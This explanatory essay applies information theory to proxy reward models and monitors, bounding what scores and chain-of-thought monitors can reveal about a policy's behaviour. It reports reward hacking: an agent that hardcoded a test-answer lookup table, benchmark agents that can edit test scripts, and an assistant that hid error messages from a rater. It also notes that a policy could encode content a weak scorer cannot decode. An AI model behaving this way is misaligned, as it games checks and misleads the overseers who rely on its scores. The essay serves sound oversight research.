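# How much a proxy reward model can tell us about a model's behaviour

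## What is a proxy reward model, and what is its score supposed to tell us?

A proxy reward model, or proxy scorer, is a function that takes an AI model's output and returns a number. The number stands in for the judgement people would give if they could examine the output properly. Developers of large language models use these scorers to train their models and then check them. Researchers call the model being scored the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. The quality people care about is called the gold reward. Experimenters usually can't measure it directly, so they use a much stronger scorer, or a panel of scorers, as the reference.

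An overseer is the person or organisation that uses scores to judge what a policy does and whether to trust it. Overseers often have little other evidence, because policies produce more output than anyone can read. The score is useful to them only as far as it tracks the gold reward, and it becomes hard to keep the score tracking the gold reward when the policy is more capable than its scorer.

### Why developers use scorers, and where the scorers come from

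Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, so it needs a reward for every output the policy tries. People cannot supply them all: *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes human ratings as "costly, slow, and inconsistent". In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers instead collect a limited number of human judgements, train a second model to predict them, and use that model to score everything else. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, explains in its *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* that this spreads the cost of laborious labelling over many outputs. Large, high-quality sets of human preferences are still expensive and slow to collect, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. A bigger budget would not remove the need for a proxy because, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of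 Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out, preferences are noisy and hard to observe, and qualities such as truthfulness resist a simple algorithmic definition.

Some scorers are fixed, meaning that a person writes the rule once and it stays the same while the policy trains. The simplest example is a suite of unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Another is a rubric, a written list of criteria that a language model with frozen parameters applies to each output. Scorers that judge stated criteria or correctness are called verifiers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, describes how the team builds test-based verifiers in bulk. Their software takes a repair that programmers made to a public code repository, separates the fix from the tests that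 came with it, and returns the repository to its broken state. It accepts the tests only if they fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. This shows that the tests can separate one bad program from one good one, but the team acknowledges that it doesn't guarantee the tests match what the written instructions ask for.

Other scorers learn from comparisons. People often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe. In one of their examples a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that such positions can change, and the user prefers the second answer. The reward model r gives each answer y to a prompt x a score, and the standard Bradley–Terry model links the scores to the choices:

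P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training searches for the function r that makes the recorded choices most probable. Developers often build r by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number.

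The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change its result. A learned score of 4 therefore means little by itself, whereas "three tests passed out of three" is at least a count of passed tests.

The kinds of scorer also have different weaknesses, according to the Qwen Team, whose assessment is a judgement and not a measurement. Tests are cheap to run and fairly hard to game, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. Language-model judges cover more of it, but a policy can learn to exploit them as it gets stronger. Human experts do well on both coverage and resistance to gaming, but they cannot keep up with the volume.

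### A coding assistant and three tests

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and three visible tests score the result. The assistant may write a program that sorts the list and returns the middle value, or the average of the middle two if the list has an even length. It may also write a program that only checks for the three test inputs and returns the expected answer for each, such as 2 for [3, 1, 2].

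| Input | Correct median | Program that sorts | Program with stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] (visible test) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| [4, 1, 3, 2] (visible test) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| [7] (visible test) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| [9, 5, 6] (not a test) | 6 | 6 | no answer |
| **Score on visible tests** | | **3 out of 3** | **3 out of 3** |

Both programs get the same score, although one solves the task and the other fails on any fourth list. Raising the score through the scorer's errors instead of better behaviour is called exploitation or, more commonly, reward hacking.

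*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark with nearly the same set-up, puts a coding agent in a folder with a problem and a file of test cases, and holds back a random 30% of the cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. The agent can cheat by writing the expected answers into its program, having the program read them from the test file, or editing the testing script. *TestJack* (2026) lists signs of such code for auditors, including constants that match expected values and chains of "if" statements that check for exactly the test inputs. It recommends changing a suspicious input slightly and running the program again.

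*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example. Agents had to build whole systems from a specification and a visible test suite, and their work was then run on hidden tests that combine the specified features without adding new requirements. One agent, assigned to write a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looks up the answers. This scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run kept the lookup table because it selected on the visible score.

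Deliberate tricks of this sort were rare in their experiments. Much more often, the parts of a system worked on their own but failed when combined. For example, one SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its handlers for joining and grouping tables shared no information. So a score can be misleading without any intention to cheat. The hidden test suites are also finite, and Zhao and colleagues caution that a small gap between the visible and hidden scores does not prove a program correct.

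### Two jobs and two flows of information

A proxy score serves as a training signal, which pushes the policy towards outputs that score well, and as a measure of behaviour for an overseer. In the compiler case, the test suite does both jobs, since the agent optimises for passing the tests and developers take passing tests as a sign that the code meets the specification. One scorer can do both jobs well. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) cites work on text summarisation in which reward models trained on comparisons were good evaluators and effective training signals.

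For training, a proxy reward model only needs to score better outputs above worse ones among those the policy currently writes. For oversight, a high score must also be evidence of good work, even after training has made high scores common. Training can reach a stage, known as overoptimisation, where the proxy score keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

A proxy reward model depends on information travelling along two routes. People's wishes have to reach the scorer, through the comparisons that raters make or the tests that programmers write, and information about the policy's outputs has to reach the overseer through the scorer. Either route can fail while the other works. The Qwen Team found tasks whose tests expected a typo as the correct output, so a score from such a test accurately reports whether an output meets a criterion that nobody holds. The second route fails in the median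 function example because the score doesn't show which program the assistant wrote, even though the three expected answers are all correct.

### How to measure the information in a score

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, puts a number on such losses. Its starting point is entropy, the average uncertainty about a quantity X before anyone observes it:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1 / p(x))

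Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) uses the example of drawing a coloured marble. If there are four equally likely colours, the entropy is 2 bits. If the colours have probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, the entropy is 1.75 bits, because the draw is easier to guess.

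Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from seeing Y:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The last term is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. In an example from *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2017), the suit of a playing card has 2 bits of entropy. Learning whether the card is red or black removes 1 bit, so colour carries 1 bit of information about suit. Learning the card's face value removes none.

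The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log (p(x) / q(x))

If someone secretly removes all the black cards from a deck, the divergence of the true suit distribution from the equal mix of four suits you expected is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. Chodrow shows that, in 100 draws, a full deck would produce a result this lopsided with a probability of roughly 10⁻³⁰. The order of p and q matters. Swapping them here makes the divergence infinite, because the full deck can produce spades and the red deck can't.

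RLHF uses this divergence to keep the policy π near its starting point π_ref. Liu and colleagues write the training objective as follows:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − τ · D(π ‖ π_ref)

A large τ keeps the policy close to its starting point, while a small τ lets it move further away to increase the score. A developer can instead set a fixed divergence budget, K.

The fourth idea ties these quantities to scorers. The data-processing inequality states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then

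I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Someone who knows only that a card is red cannot work out whether it is a heart or a diamond, however they reason about it. In Chodrow's proof, the information that Y and Z together give about X equals what Z gives plus whatever Y adds, and it also equals what Y gives plus whatever Z adds. Z adds nothing once Y is known, and what Y adds to Z cannot be negative, so Z alone can never give more information about X than Y does. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) state that the rule also covers processing that involves chance, so it applies to a judge that sometimes gives the same output different marks.

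For the coding assistant, let X be whether the program really solves the task, Y the program text and Z the test score. Suppose the assistant writes a program that sorts half the time and one that stores the answers the other half. X then has 1 bit of entropy, and the program text determines X, so I(X; Y) is 1 bit. The score is always three out of three, so I(X; Z) is 0, and an overseer who sees only the score learns nothing about X. The inequality does not require this loss, since a hidden fourth test would distinguish these two programs and recover the whole bit. If the scorer also receives a log of the assistant's commands, the score can carry at most the information about X in the program and log together.

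### Capacity mismatch

Many scorers fall far below that ceiling because they lack the size, computing time, knowledge or access needed to judge the behaviour. This is called capacity mismatch. The relevant measure for such a scorer is usable information, the part of the mutual information that a given limited class of scorers can use to make better predictions.

A mismatch in size means that the scoring model has too few parameters to represent the difference between good work and an imitation of it. Wang and colleagues name limited model capacity as one reason why scorers compress, giving different behaviours the same score. They present this as a hypothesis that organises a large literature. In a hypothetical example, a scorer might give a valid proof and a fabricated argument equal marks.

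Some outputs take more work to check than the scorer has time for. AISI suggests modelling flawed human judgement partly as a gap in time complexity between the AI model and the person who rates it. In SpecBench, for example, the reference solutions average about 19,500 lines, and the longest, an operating-system kernel, has about 110,000, while the visible test suites average 59 tests.

A judge may lack the knowledge it needs. For example, instructions in the Qwen Team's data referred to private Slack discussions that no judge could open. The team also measured how much additional knowledge helps. They asked a language-model judge whether each task's tests matched its instructions, and compared its answers with human labels. When the judge received the correct fix as well as worked examples, its recall (the share of true cases it found) rose from 78.7% to 87.2%. Its precision (the share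 of its positive calls that were right) fell from 78.7% to 75.9%, so the extra knowledge helped modestly overall.

The last form is a partial view of the output. Tests run on the finished code, so a fix that the assistant copied from the internet scores the same as one it worked out. Human raters can also miss how a result was produced, and a reward model that learns from their ratings can pick up their mistakes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software by typing commands. The installation fails in two sessions, but in one of them the assistant redirects the error message so that it never appears on the screen. A rater who takes the lack of visible errors as a good sign prefers that session, and training then rewards hiding errors. The Alignment Project, a global fund (AISI, *The Alignment Project*), lists "Reward modelling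 under partial-information" among its research problems. This is the problem of how reward models learn when human judges see only part of a model's output.

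## What is the most that any score can reveal about behaviour?

No scorer, however large or fast and however well it uses its input, can reveal more about a policy's behaviour than its input contains or than its scores can encode. A weaker scorer reveals less than these limits allow.

### What goes into the scorer

As before, let X be the fact about behaviour that the overseer wants to know, Y the policy's output and Z the score. The data-processing inequality, I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), holds however good the scorer is, so a better scorer cannot make up for information that the output lacks.

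*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example. A user wanted to know what it costs, on average, to build another storey onto a house. The system looked up three passages and replied that they held too little information to give a figure. A language-model judge given only this answer found no error in three separate runs, which is understandable, since declining to guess is often right. When the judge was also given the passages, it flagged the answer, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Here X is whether the answer agrees with the passages, and the answer alone contains almost no information about that.

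Kumar and colleagues then ran the same judges with and without the source material. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective items a judge flags and the share of good items it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5. On one benchmark, three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. On another, the most capable judge without the source did worse than a mid-tier judge that had it. General knowledge gives a judge some information beyond the output, but it helped little here.

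The team committed to 83 testable claims before running the experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 50 went in the predicted direction and only 32 met the team's numerical threshold. So the theory predicts the size of such effects poorly, although the gap between judges with and without the source is large.

### How many scores can come out

Mutual information is symmetric, so I(X; Z) also equals H(Z) − H(Z | X). The last term is never negative. If the score has k levels, its entropy is largest when all k are equally common, which gives a second ceiling:

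I(X; Z) ≤ H(Z) ≤ log₂ k

A pass/fail mark carries at most 1 bit per output, and a whole-number mark from 0 to 100 carries at most 6.7 bits. A set of n scores with k levels each has kⁿ possible patterns, so it carries at most n log₂ k bits. *QUIET* (2026), a benchmark for creative writing, applies this formula to a rubric that rates a story on five dimensions with five points each, and gets 5 × log₂ 5, or about 11.6 bits.

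Scores usually carry less information than this, because some levels are much more common than others. If 95% of outputs fail a test, the pass/fail result has 0.29 bits of entropy. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents design algorithms, uses a graded score for a similar reason: most submissions on most tasks don't beat the baseline, and a yes/no result would treat them all alike. *STRIDE* (2026), which trains models with written feedback on their reasoning, applies the same bound to pass/fail rewards. Two solutions can go wrong at different steps and both score 0, so the policy can't learn from the reward where either mistake occurred.

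The maximum can be reached in principle. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) studied simple environments with n states and m possible actions in each. They proved that if all environments are equally likely beforehand, learning which fixed choice of one action per state is optimal gives exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment. This is because each of the mⁿ possible choices is equally likely to be optimal, and almost every environment has only one optimal choice.

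A language-model judge often has a probability for each possible mark but discards this information and reports only the most probable mark. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows that this gives different assessments the same score. For example, a judge might put 90% on a mark of 4 and 10% on a mark of 1 for one response, but 55% on a 4 and 45% on a 1 for another. Both responses get a 4. Reporting the average mark would distinguish them, with scores of 3.7 and 2.65.

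A single score with 1,024 levels can carry 10 bits. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that even a huge reward model passes on only a few bits if it outputs a single number, but that limit holds only for coarse scores. The paper's other point still holds for fine ones. A policy that trains on one number gets pushed in only one direction at a time, however many qualities went into the number.

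### What adding up criteria loses

Rubrics are where this matters most, because a rubric produces many judgements and training usually needs a single reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to get one. A judge can mark each criterion separately and a formula can then combine the marks, or the judge can read all the criteria and produce one overall number. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula for separate marks:

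R = (Σ wᵢ sᵢ) / (sum of the positive weights), limited to the range 0 to 1

Each sᵢ is 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight, which is negative for behaviour to avoid.

Suppose a score adds up ten equally weighted criteria, and outputs meet each one half the time, independently of the others. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely lists of results, so the full list carries 10 bits. The number of criteria met has eleven possible values and an entropy of only about 2.7 bits, so the score loses the other 7.3 bits.

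| Criteria met | Different lists with this total | Share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 1 each | 0.2% |
| 1 or 9 | 10 each | 2.0% |
| 2 or 8 | 45 each | 8.8% |
| 3 or 7 | 120 each | 23.4% |
| 4 or 6 | 210 each | 41.0% |
| 5 | 252 | 24.6% |

Suppose the rubric is for medical answers, with five criteria about accuracy and five about presentation. An entirely accurate but badly presented answer scores 5, and so does a well-presented answer that is wrong on every point. Another 250 combinations also score 5. Only totals of 0 and 10 show exactly which criteria an answer met, and together they occur once in 512 outputs if all combinations are equally likely.

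Different weights can avoid the loss. With weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, every list of marks has its own total, so the single number carries all 10 bits. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) makes the general point that one number can have as many levels as there are lists, provided no two lists add up to the same total. But these weights make the tenth criterion worth more than the other nine together. Few rubric designers would want that, because the weights also have to express priorities. Storing the separate marks for the overseer is simpler, even if training uses only the sum.

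When a score is a sum over criteria, an output can also make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tries to prevent this by setting the reward to zero if the output fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more.

A simplified gate makes the first of the ten criteria essential, so the score is zero if the output misses it and otherwise the number of criteria met. This score carries about 2.3 bits, less than the plain sum. But it always reveals whether the output met the essential criterion, which is a full bit, whereas the plain sum gives only about 0.08 bits on that question. A plain total of 7, for example, implies only a 70% chance that the output met that criterion.

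Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) studies judges that give each criterion a continuous score, and finds that the gap between the scores for meeting and missing a criterion can vary from one criterion to another, even when the judge gets every criterion right. If one criterion's score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when an output meets it and another's rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the first counts four times as much in the total.

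### Fano's inequality

Bits limit how often anyone can be right, and Fano's inequality gives the connection. Suppose a policy has one of M equally likely behaviours, V, and an overseer uses the scores to make a guess, V̂. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give the standard form, which in bits is:

P(V̂ ≠ V) ≥ 1 − (I(V; V̂) + 1) / log₂ M

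The left side is the probability that the guess is wrong. I(V; V̂) is the information the guess contains about the true behaviour, and by the data processing inequality it can't exceed the information in the scores. The uncertainty at the start is log₂ M. The extra 1 comes from the proof, which splits the uncertainty remaining after the guess into two parts. Whether the guess is right is a yes/no question, so it accounts for at most 1 bit. If the guess is wrong, there are M − 1 behaviours left, which account for at most log₂(M − 1) bits.

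Suppose there are 1,024 behaviours and the overseer has five pass/fail scores. The starting uncertainty is 10 bits and the scores carry at most 5, so the error rate is at least 1 − 6/10, or 40%. This holds for any scorer and any way of interpreting the scores.

The true error rate is far higher than the minimum given by Fano's inequality. Five pass/fail scores can form only 32 patterns, so the overseer can correctly identify at most 32 of the 1,024 behaviours and will be wrong at least 96.9% of the time. Scarlett and Cevher acknowledge that other methods can give tighter bounds than Fano's inequality on problems of limited size.

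Fano's inequality is more useful when scores are noisy. If each pass/fail score is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, it carries at most 0.53 bits. By the formula, naming the right behaviour 90% of the time requires at least 8 bits, and so at least 16 scores, whereas counting patterns would suggest that 10 might be enough. Scarlett and Cevher show that the information adds up in the same way if the overseer chooses each test after seeing the earlier results. Adaptive testing can help the overseer choose more informative tests, but each test still has its own limit. The same inequality bounds what a reward model can learn from human feedback.

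The overseer may not need to identify the exact behaviour. If the 1,024 behaviours fall into 32 groups of 32, and the overseer only needs to know the group, the starting uncertainty is 5 bits. Five pass/fail scores could then be enough, provided that together they distinguish all 32 groups.

### Rare faults

Many of the behaviours that worry overseers are rare, which changes the calculation. If 1 output in 1,000 has a fault, the entropy of "faulty or not" is about 0.0114 bits per output. Someone who always guesses "not faulty" is right 99.9% of the time but learns nothing about which outputs are faulty.

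Suppose a scorer flags 90% of faulty outputs and 1% of good ones. If 100 of 100,000 outputs are faulty, it flags 90 faulty outputs and 999 good ones, so only about 8% of the outputs it flags are faulty. Its flags give about 0.0055 bits of information per output about whether the output is faulty, a little under half of the 0.0114-bit maximum.

Software that monitors computer networks for attacks has the same problem, which Stefan Axelsson described in 2000 as the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022) writes in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the data-mining detectors popular at that time failed because they could not get their false-alarm rates low enough. In *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability*, Gu, Fogla and colleagues proposed rating a detector by I(X; Z) / H(X), the share of the original uncertainty that its alarms remove. Their measure gives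 the following results for the scorer above and two improved versions of it.

| Faults caught | False alarms among good outputs | Alarms that are right | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 8% | 48% |
| 99% | 1% | 9% | 56% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 47% | 70% |

Cutting missed faults by a factor of ten helps much less than cutting false alarms by a factor of ten, because false alarms come from good outputs, which far outnumber faulty ones. Gu and colleagues found the same pattern for attacks that make up 1 in 100,000 events.

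But entropy depends on how often a fault happens, not on how much damage it does, so the amount is only 0.0114 bits whether the fault is a typo or a deleted database. By the same measure, an overseer would learn far more from a scorer that reports whether each output has an even number of words.

### When one scorer is better than another

A few bits can greatly improve the choice of a model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) considers developers who train several models without any feedback on correctness and then use a verifier to pick one. Choosing among eight finished runs gives them at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits from the verifier. If exactly one of the eight works, those 3 bits raise the chance of picking it from 12.5% to 100%.

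More material can also make a judge worse. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source kept 98% of its recall, while placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 percentage points. A perfect judge would ignore the irrelevant documents, so this loss comes from the judge's weakness. A deeper problem, which affects even perfect judges, is that the value of a score depends on the decision it is used for.

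In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for every decision. His condition uses garbling. Score A is a garbling of score B if someone who has only B could produce A, with the right probabilities, by processing B and perhaps adding random noise. A pass/fail mark is a garbling of a total out of ten if the pass mark is fixed, and the total is a garbling of the full list of results.

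Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, state Blackwell's theorem that scorer A is at least as good as scorer B for every decision and every mix of behaviours if and only if B's score is a garbling of A's. If B's score is a garbling of A's, anyone who has A's score can turn it into B's and act as they would have with B, so having A is never a disadvantage. The converse is harder to prove. If B's score isn't a garbling of A's, B is better for some decision.

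Many pairs of scorers can't be ranked. The full list of ten results is better than both the plain total and the gated score for every decision, but neither of those two is always better than the other. The gated score is better for checking the essential criterion, and the plain total is better for estimating how many criteria the output met.

If A is better than B in Blackwell's sense, then A also carries at least as many bits. The reverse can fail badly, as one of Rauh and colleagues' examples shows. In a version adapted for an overseer who releases or blocks outputs, 3/8 of the outputs are trivial, and the overseer's decision on them doesn't matter. Another 3/8 are useful, and the overseer gains 1 point for releasing one. The remaining 1/4 are harmful, and the overseer gains 1 point for blocking one. Two scorers each give every output a score of 0 or 1.

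| Scorer | Outputs that score 0 | Outputs that score 1 | Information | Best average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 bits | 0.375 |
| A | ½ trivial, ½ useful | ¼ trivial, ¼ useful, ½ harmful | 0.31 bits | 0.5 |
| B | ¾ trivial, ¼ useful | ½ useful, ½ harmful | 0.66 bits | 0.375 |

Scorer B carries more than twice as much information as A, but an overseer who uses it does no better than one who ignores it and releases everything. B is good at identifying trivial outputs, which have no bearing on the decision. A scorer that showed only whether an output was harmful would carry 0.81 bits and give the maximum gain of 0.625, so a single pass/fail mark is enough when it captures the distinction that matters for the decision.

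Two scorers can carry the same number of bits and still differ in value. Suppose one verifier never passes a bad output but rejects 10% of good ones, and another never rejects a good output but passes 10% of bad ones. If good and bad outputs are equally common, each verifier carries 0.76 bits. An overseer who worries most about harmful outputs should choose the first, while one who worries most about wasted work should choose the second. Rauh and colleagues give a similar pair of mirror-image channels, which yield 1.4 and 1.45 under the same payoffs.

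For a yes/no question, this comparison can be made on a graph. Engineers in Gu and colleagues' field plot the share of attacks that a detector catches against its false-alarm rate, for every setting of its alarm threshold. If one detector's curve lies above the other's throughout, that detector is better no matter how harmful each kind of error is. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how harmful a missed attack is compared with a false alarm.

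Statisticians can also measure how far two scorers are from having a ranking. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) points to Le Cam's deficiency, which measures how closely we can imitate one scorer's results by processing the other's. It is zero when the imitation is perfect, which is Blackwell's condition.

The ranking can also depend on what else the overseer knows. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) shows that two sources that can't be ranked on their own can sometimes be ranked when the decision maker also has a third, independent source. A scorer that is better than another only for some decisions can therefore become at least as good for all of them when the overseer has the right additional evidence.

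## What does a scorer miss when it is weaker than the behaviour it judges?

Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited skill and computing time could learn from an output, but a real reader may learn much less. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that an encrypted message carries as much information about any question as the plain text does, because unlimited computing could turn one into the other. Yet a language model can't answer the question from the encrypted version. Similarly, a scorer that is too weak for a policy's outputs can miss information in them, even if nobody has tried to hide it.

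### Usable information

Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited reader with one who may use only a certain set of prediction rules, which they call a predictive family, V. For a scorer, V might contain every rule that a particular neural network can represent, or only rules that add up weighted features.

From here on, the notation follows this literature. X is the prompt, O is the policy's output, and Y is the fact the overseer wants to know, such as whether a program is faulty.

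Each rule f in V gives a probability to each value that Y could have. The forecast f(O) depends on the output, and f(∅) is the forecast without it. A forecast costs log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to the true value. A 50% forecast always costs 1 bit, while a 90% forecast costs 0.15 bits if it is right and 3.3 bits if it is wrong. The V-entropy is the lowest average cost that rules in V can reach or approach, and usable information is the difference that seeing the output makes:

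H_V(Y) = min over f in V of the average of log₂(1 / f(∅)(Y))

H_V(Y | O) = min over f in V of the average of log₂(1 / f(O)(Y))

I_V(O → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | O)

The definition requires V to let the scorer ignore the output, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. For a smaller V, usable information is at most the mutual information, as long as V includes the best forecast that ignores the output.

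### A fault that a linear scorer cannot use

Suppose a program saves data to a file in format a and later reads it back in format b, where each format is either 0 or 1. The program is faulty if a and b differ. If all four combinations are equally common, half of the programs are faulty, and a and b together determine which ones, so they carry one bit of information about the fault.

A linear scorer computes s = w₀ + w₁a + w₂b and estimates the probability of a fault as σ(s), where σ is the logistic function used in the Bradley–Terry model.

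| Saving format a | Reading format b | Faulty? | Linear score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | w₀ |
| 0 | 1 | yes | w₀ + w₂ |
| 1 | 0 | yes | w₀ + w₁ |
| 1 | 1 | no | w₀ + w₁ + w₂ |

The scores of the two faulty programs add up to 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂, and so do the scores of the two sound ones. Let m be the score's margin in the correct direction, which is s for a faulty program and −s for a sound one. Then m averages zero over the four programs, whatever the weights. The log loss of a forecast, log₂(1 + e^(−m)), is convex in m, so its average is at least its value at m = 0, which is 1 bit. Forecasting 50% every time also gives a loss of 1 bit. The scorer's usable information is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 bits, even though the output determines whether the program is faulty.

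Computer scientists call this pattern parity. The proof also works for longer outputs with n ≥ 2 settings, where a fault occurs if an odd number of settings are on.

A linear score is still slightly useful here. An overseer who flags every program for which a + b is at least 1 is right for three of the four combinations. The one mistake is (1, 1), which has the highest score, and a scorer that forecasts with σ(s) is penalised so heavily for that confident mistake that it does no better than a coin toss. An overseer who kept a record of how often flags were right could extract 0.31 bits from them. Usable information therefore depends on everything the scorer is allowed to do, including how it turns a score into a probability.

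### Why preprocessing helps

Now suppose that a small program multiplies a by b and passes the product to the scorer along with a and b. The fault equals a + b − 2ab, which is linear in a, b and ab, so the scorer can predict every fault with near certainty. The scorer's usable information about the fault rises from 0 to 1 bit.

The data-processing inequality still holds, because it limits mutual information, which was 1 bit both before and after the multiplication. The software did a computation that the scorer couldn't do, which has the same effect as giving the scorer a larger family V. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why machine-learning systems benefit from computing features first.

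Running a program on a test input is preprocessing in this sense. The program's text already determines the result, but a rule that only compares two numbers can use the result but not the text. Processing can also reduce usable information. Cryptographers believe that some functions are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, so a policy could in principle write something in a form that is easy to produce but that a limited scorer can't decode.

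Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, measured usable information in more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They had one model, GPT-5-mini, select or pass over listings. They then trained a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict those choices with and without the listing's text, and measured usable information as the difference in prediction loss. After ChatGPT's release, the text's usable information about the choices rose by 0.143 bits, more than 40% of the largest possible rise. A human study of the same listings found little or no change in the information that people could use. The data are observational, so they don't settle why the listings changed, but they do show that usable information can rise for a model with little or no change for people.

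### When the scorer reads the policy's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can give this text to a second model, called a monitor, which checks it for signs of cheating. In its reasoning, the model being judged might plainly write out a plan that a weak scorer could not work out from the finished code.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) derive limits on what a monitor can gain from reading a model's chain of thought in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. In their set-up, the policy reads a prompt X, writes reasoning Z, and then writes an output O that depends on both. The attribute Y that the monitor tries to detect, such as whether code only works on the tests, depends only on the prompt and the output. They acknowledge that this may leave out attributes of the model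 itself, such as whether it has noticed that it is being tested.

An ideal monitor knows the exact probability of every output given the prompt and reasoning, and the exact probability of the attribute given the output. The uplift δ is the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning, minus the accuracy of one that reads only the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

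where I(Y; Z | X) is the information in nats that the reasoning adds about the attribute for someone who already has the prompt.

An ideal monitor names the most probable value of Y, so its expected accuracy is the highest probability in its forecast. Reading the reasoning changes the forecast, but the highest probability can't rise by more than the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Pinsker's inequality limits that sum to √(2D), where D is the KL divergence between the new forecast and the old one. The average of D is I(Y; Z | X), and an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average, so reading the reasoning raises accuracy by at most √(2 I(Y; Z | X)) on average.

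With 0.02 nats of information, the bound allows an uplift of √0.04, or 20 percentage points. For a yes/no attribute, the ideal prompt-only monitor is already right at least half the time, so no uplift can exceed 50 points. The bound reaches 50 points at 0.125 nats and adds no constraint beyond that, but Fano's inequality, which Anwar and colleagues also apply, is still useful there. The table assumes that the prompt leaves yes and no equally likely.

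| Information from the reasoning | Most uplift under the square-root bound | Highest accuracy under Fano's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 nats (0.007 bits) | 10 points | 55% |
| 0.02 nats (0.029 bits) | 20 points | 60% |
| 0.082 nats (0.119 bits) | 41 points | 70% |
| 0.125 nats (0.18 bits) | 50 points | 74% |
| 0.368 nats (0.531 bits) | no limit | 90% |
| 0.637 nats (0.919 bits) | no limit | 99% |

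The square-root bound can be tightened. When one probability in a forecast rises, the others fall by the same total, so the highest probability can rise by at most half the sum of the absolute changes. This lowers the limit to √(I/2), which allows a gain of 10 points at 0.02 nats and no longer constrains accuracy at 0.5 nats. By Fano's inequality, 90% accuracy requires more than four times as much information as 70%.

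### Reasoning can match the output and still hide the fault

An obvious check is whether the reasoning has anything to do with the output. Anwar and colleagues show that this is necessary but not sufficient. Because the attribute depends only on the prompt and output,

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The information that the reasoning carries about the output is the sum of its information about the attribute and its information about everything else in the output. If this total is zero, both parts are zero and a monitor gains nothing from the reasoning. If the total is positive, the reasoning may still carry no information about the attribute.

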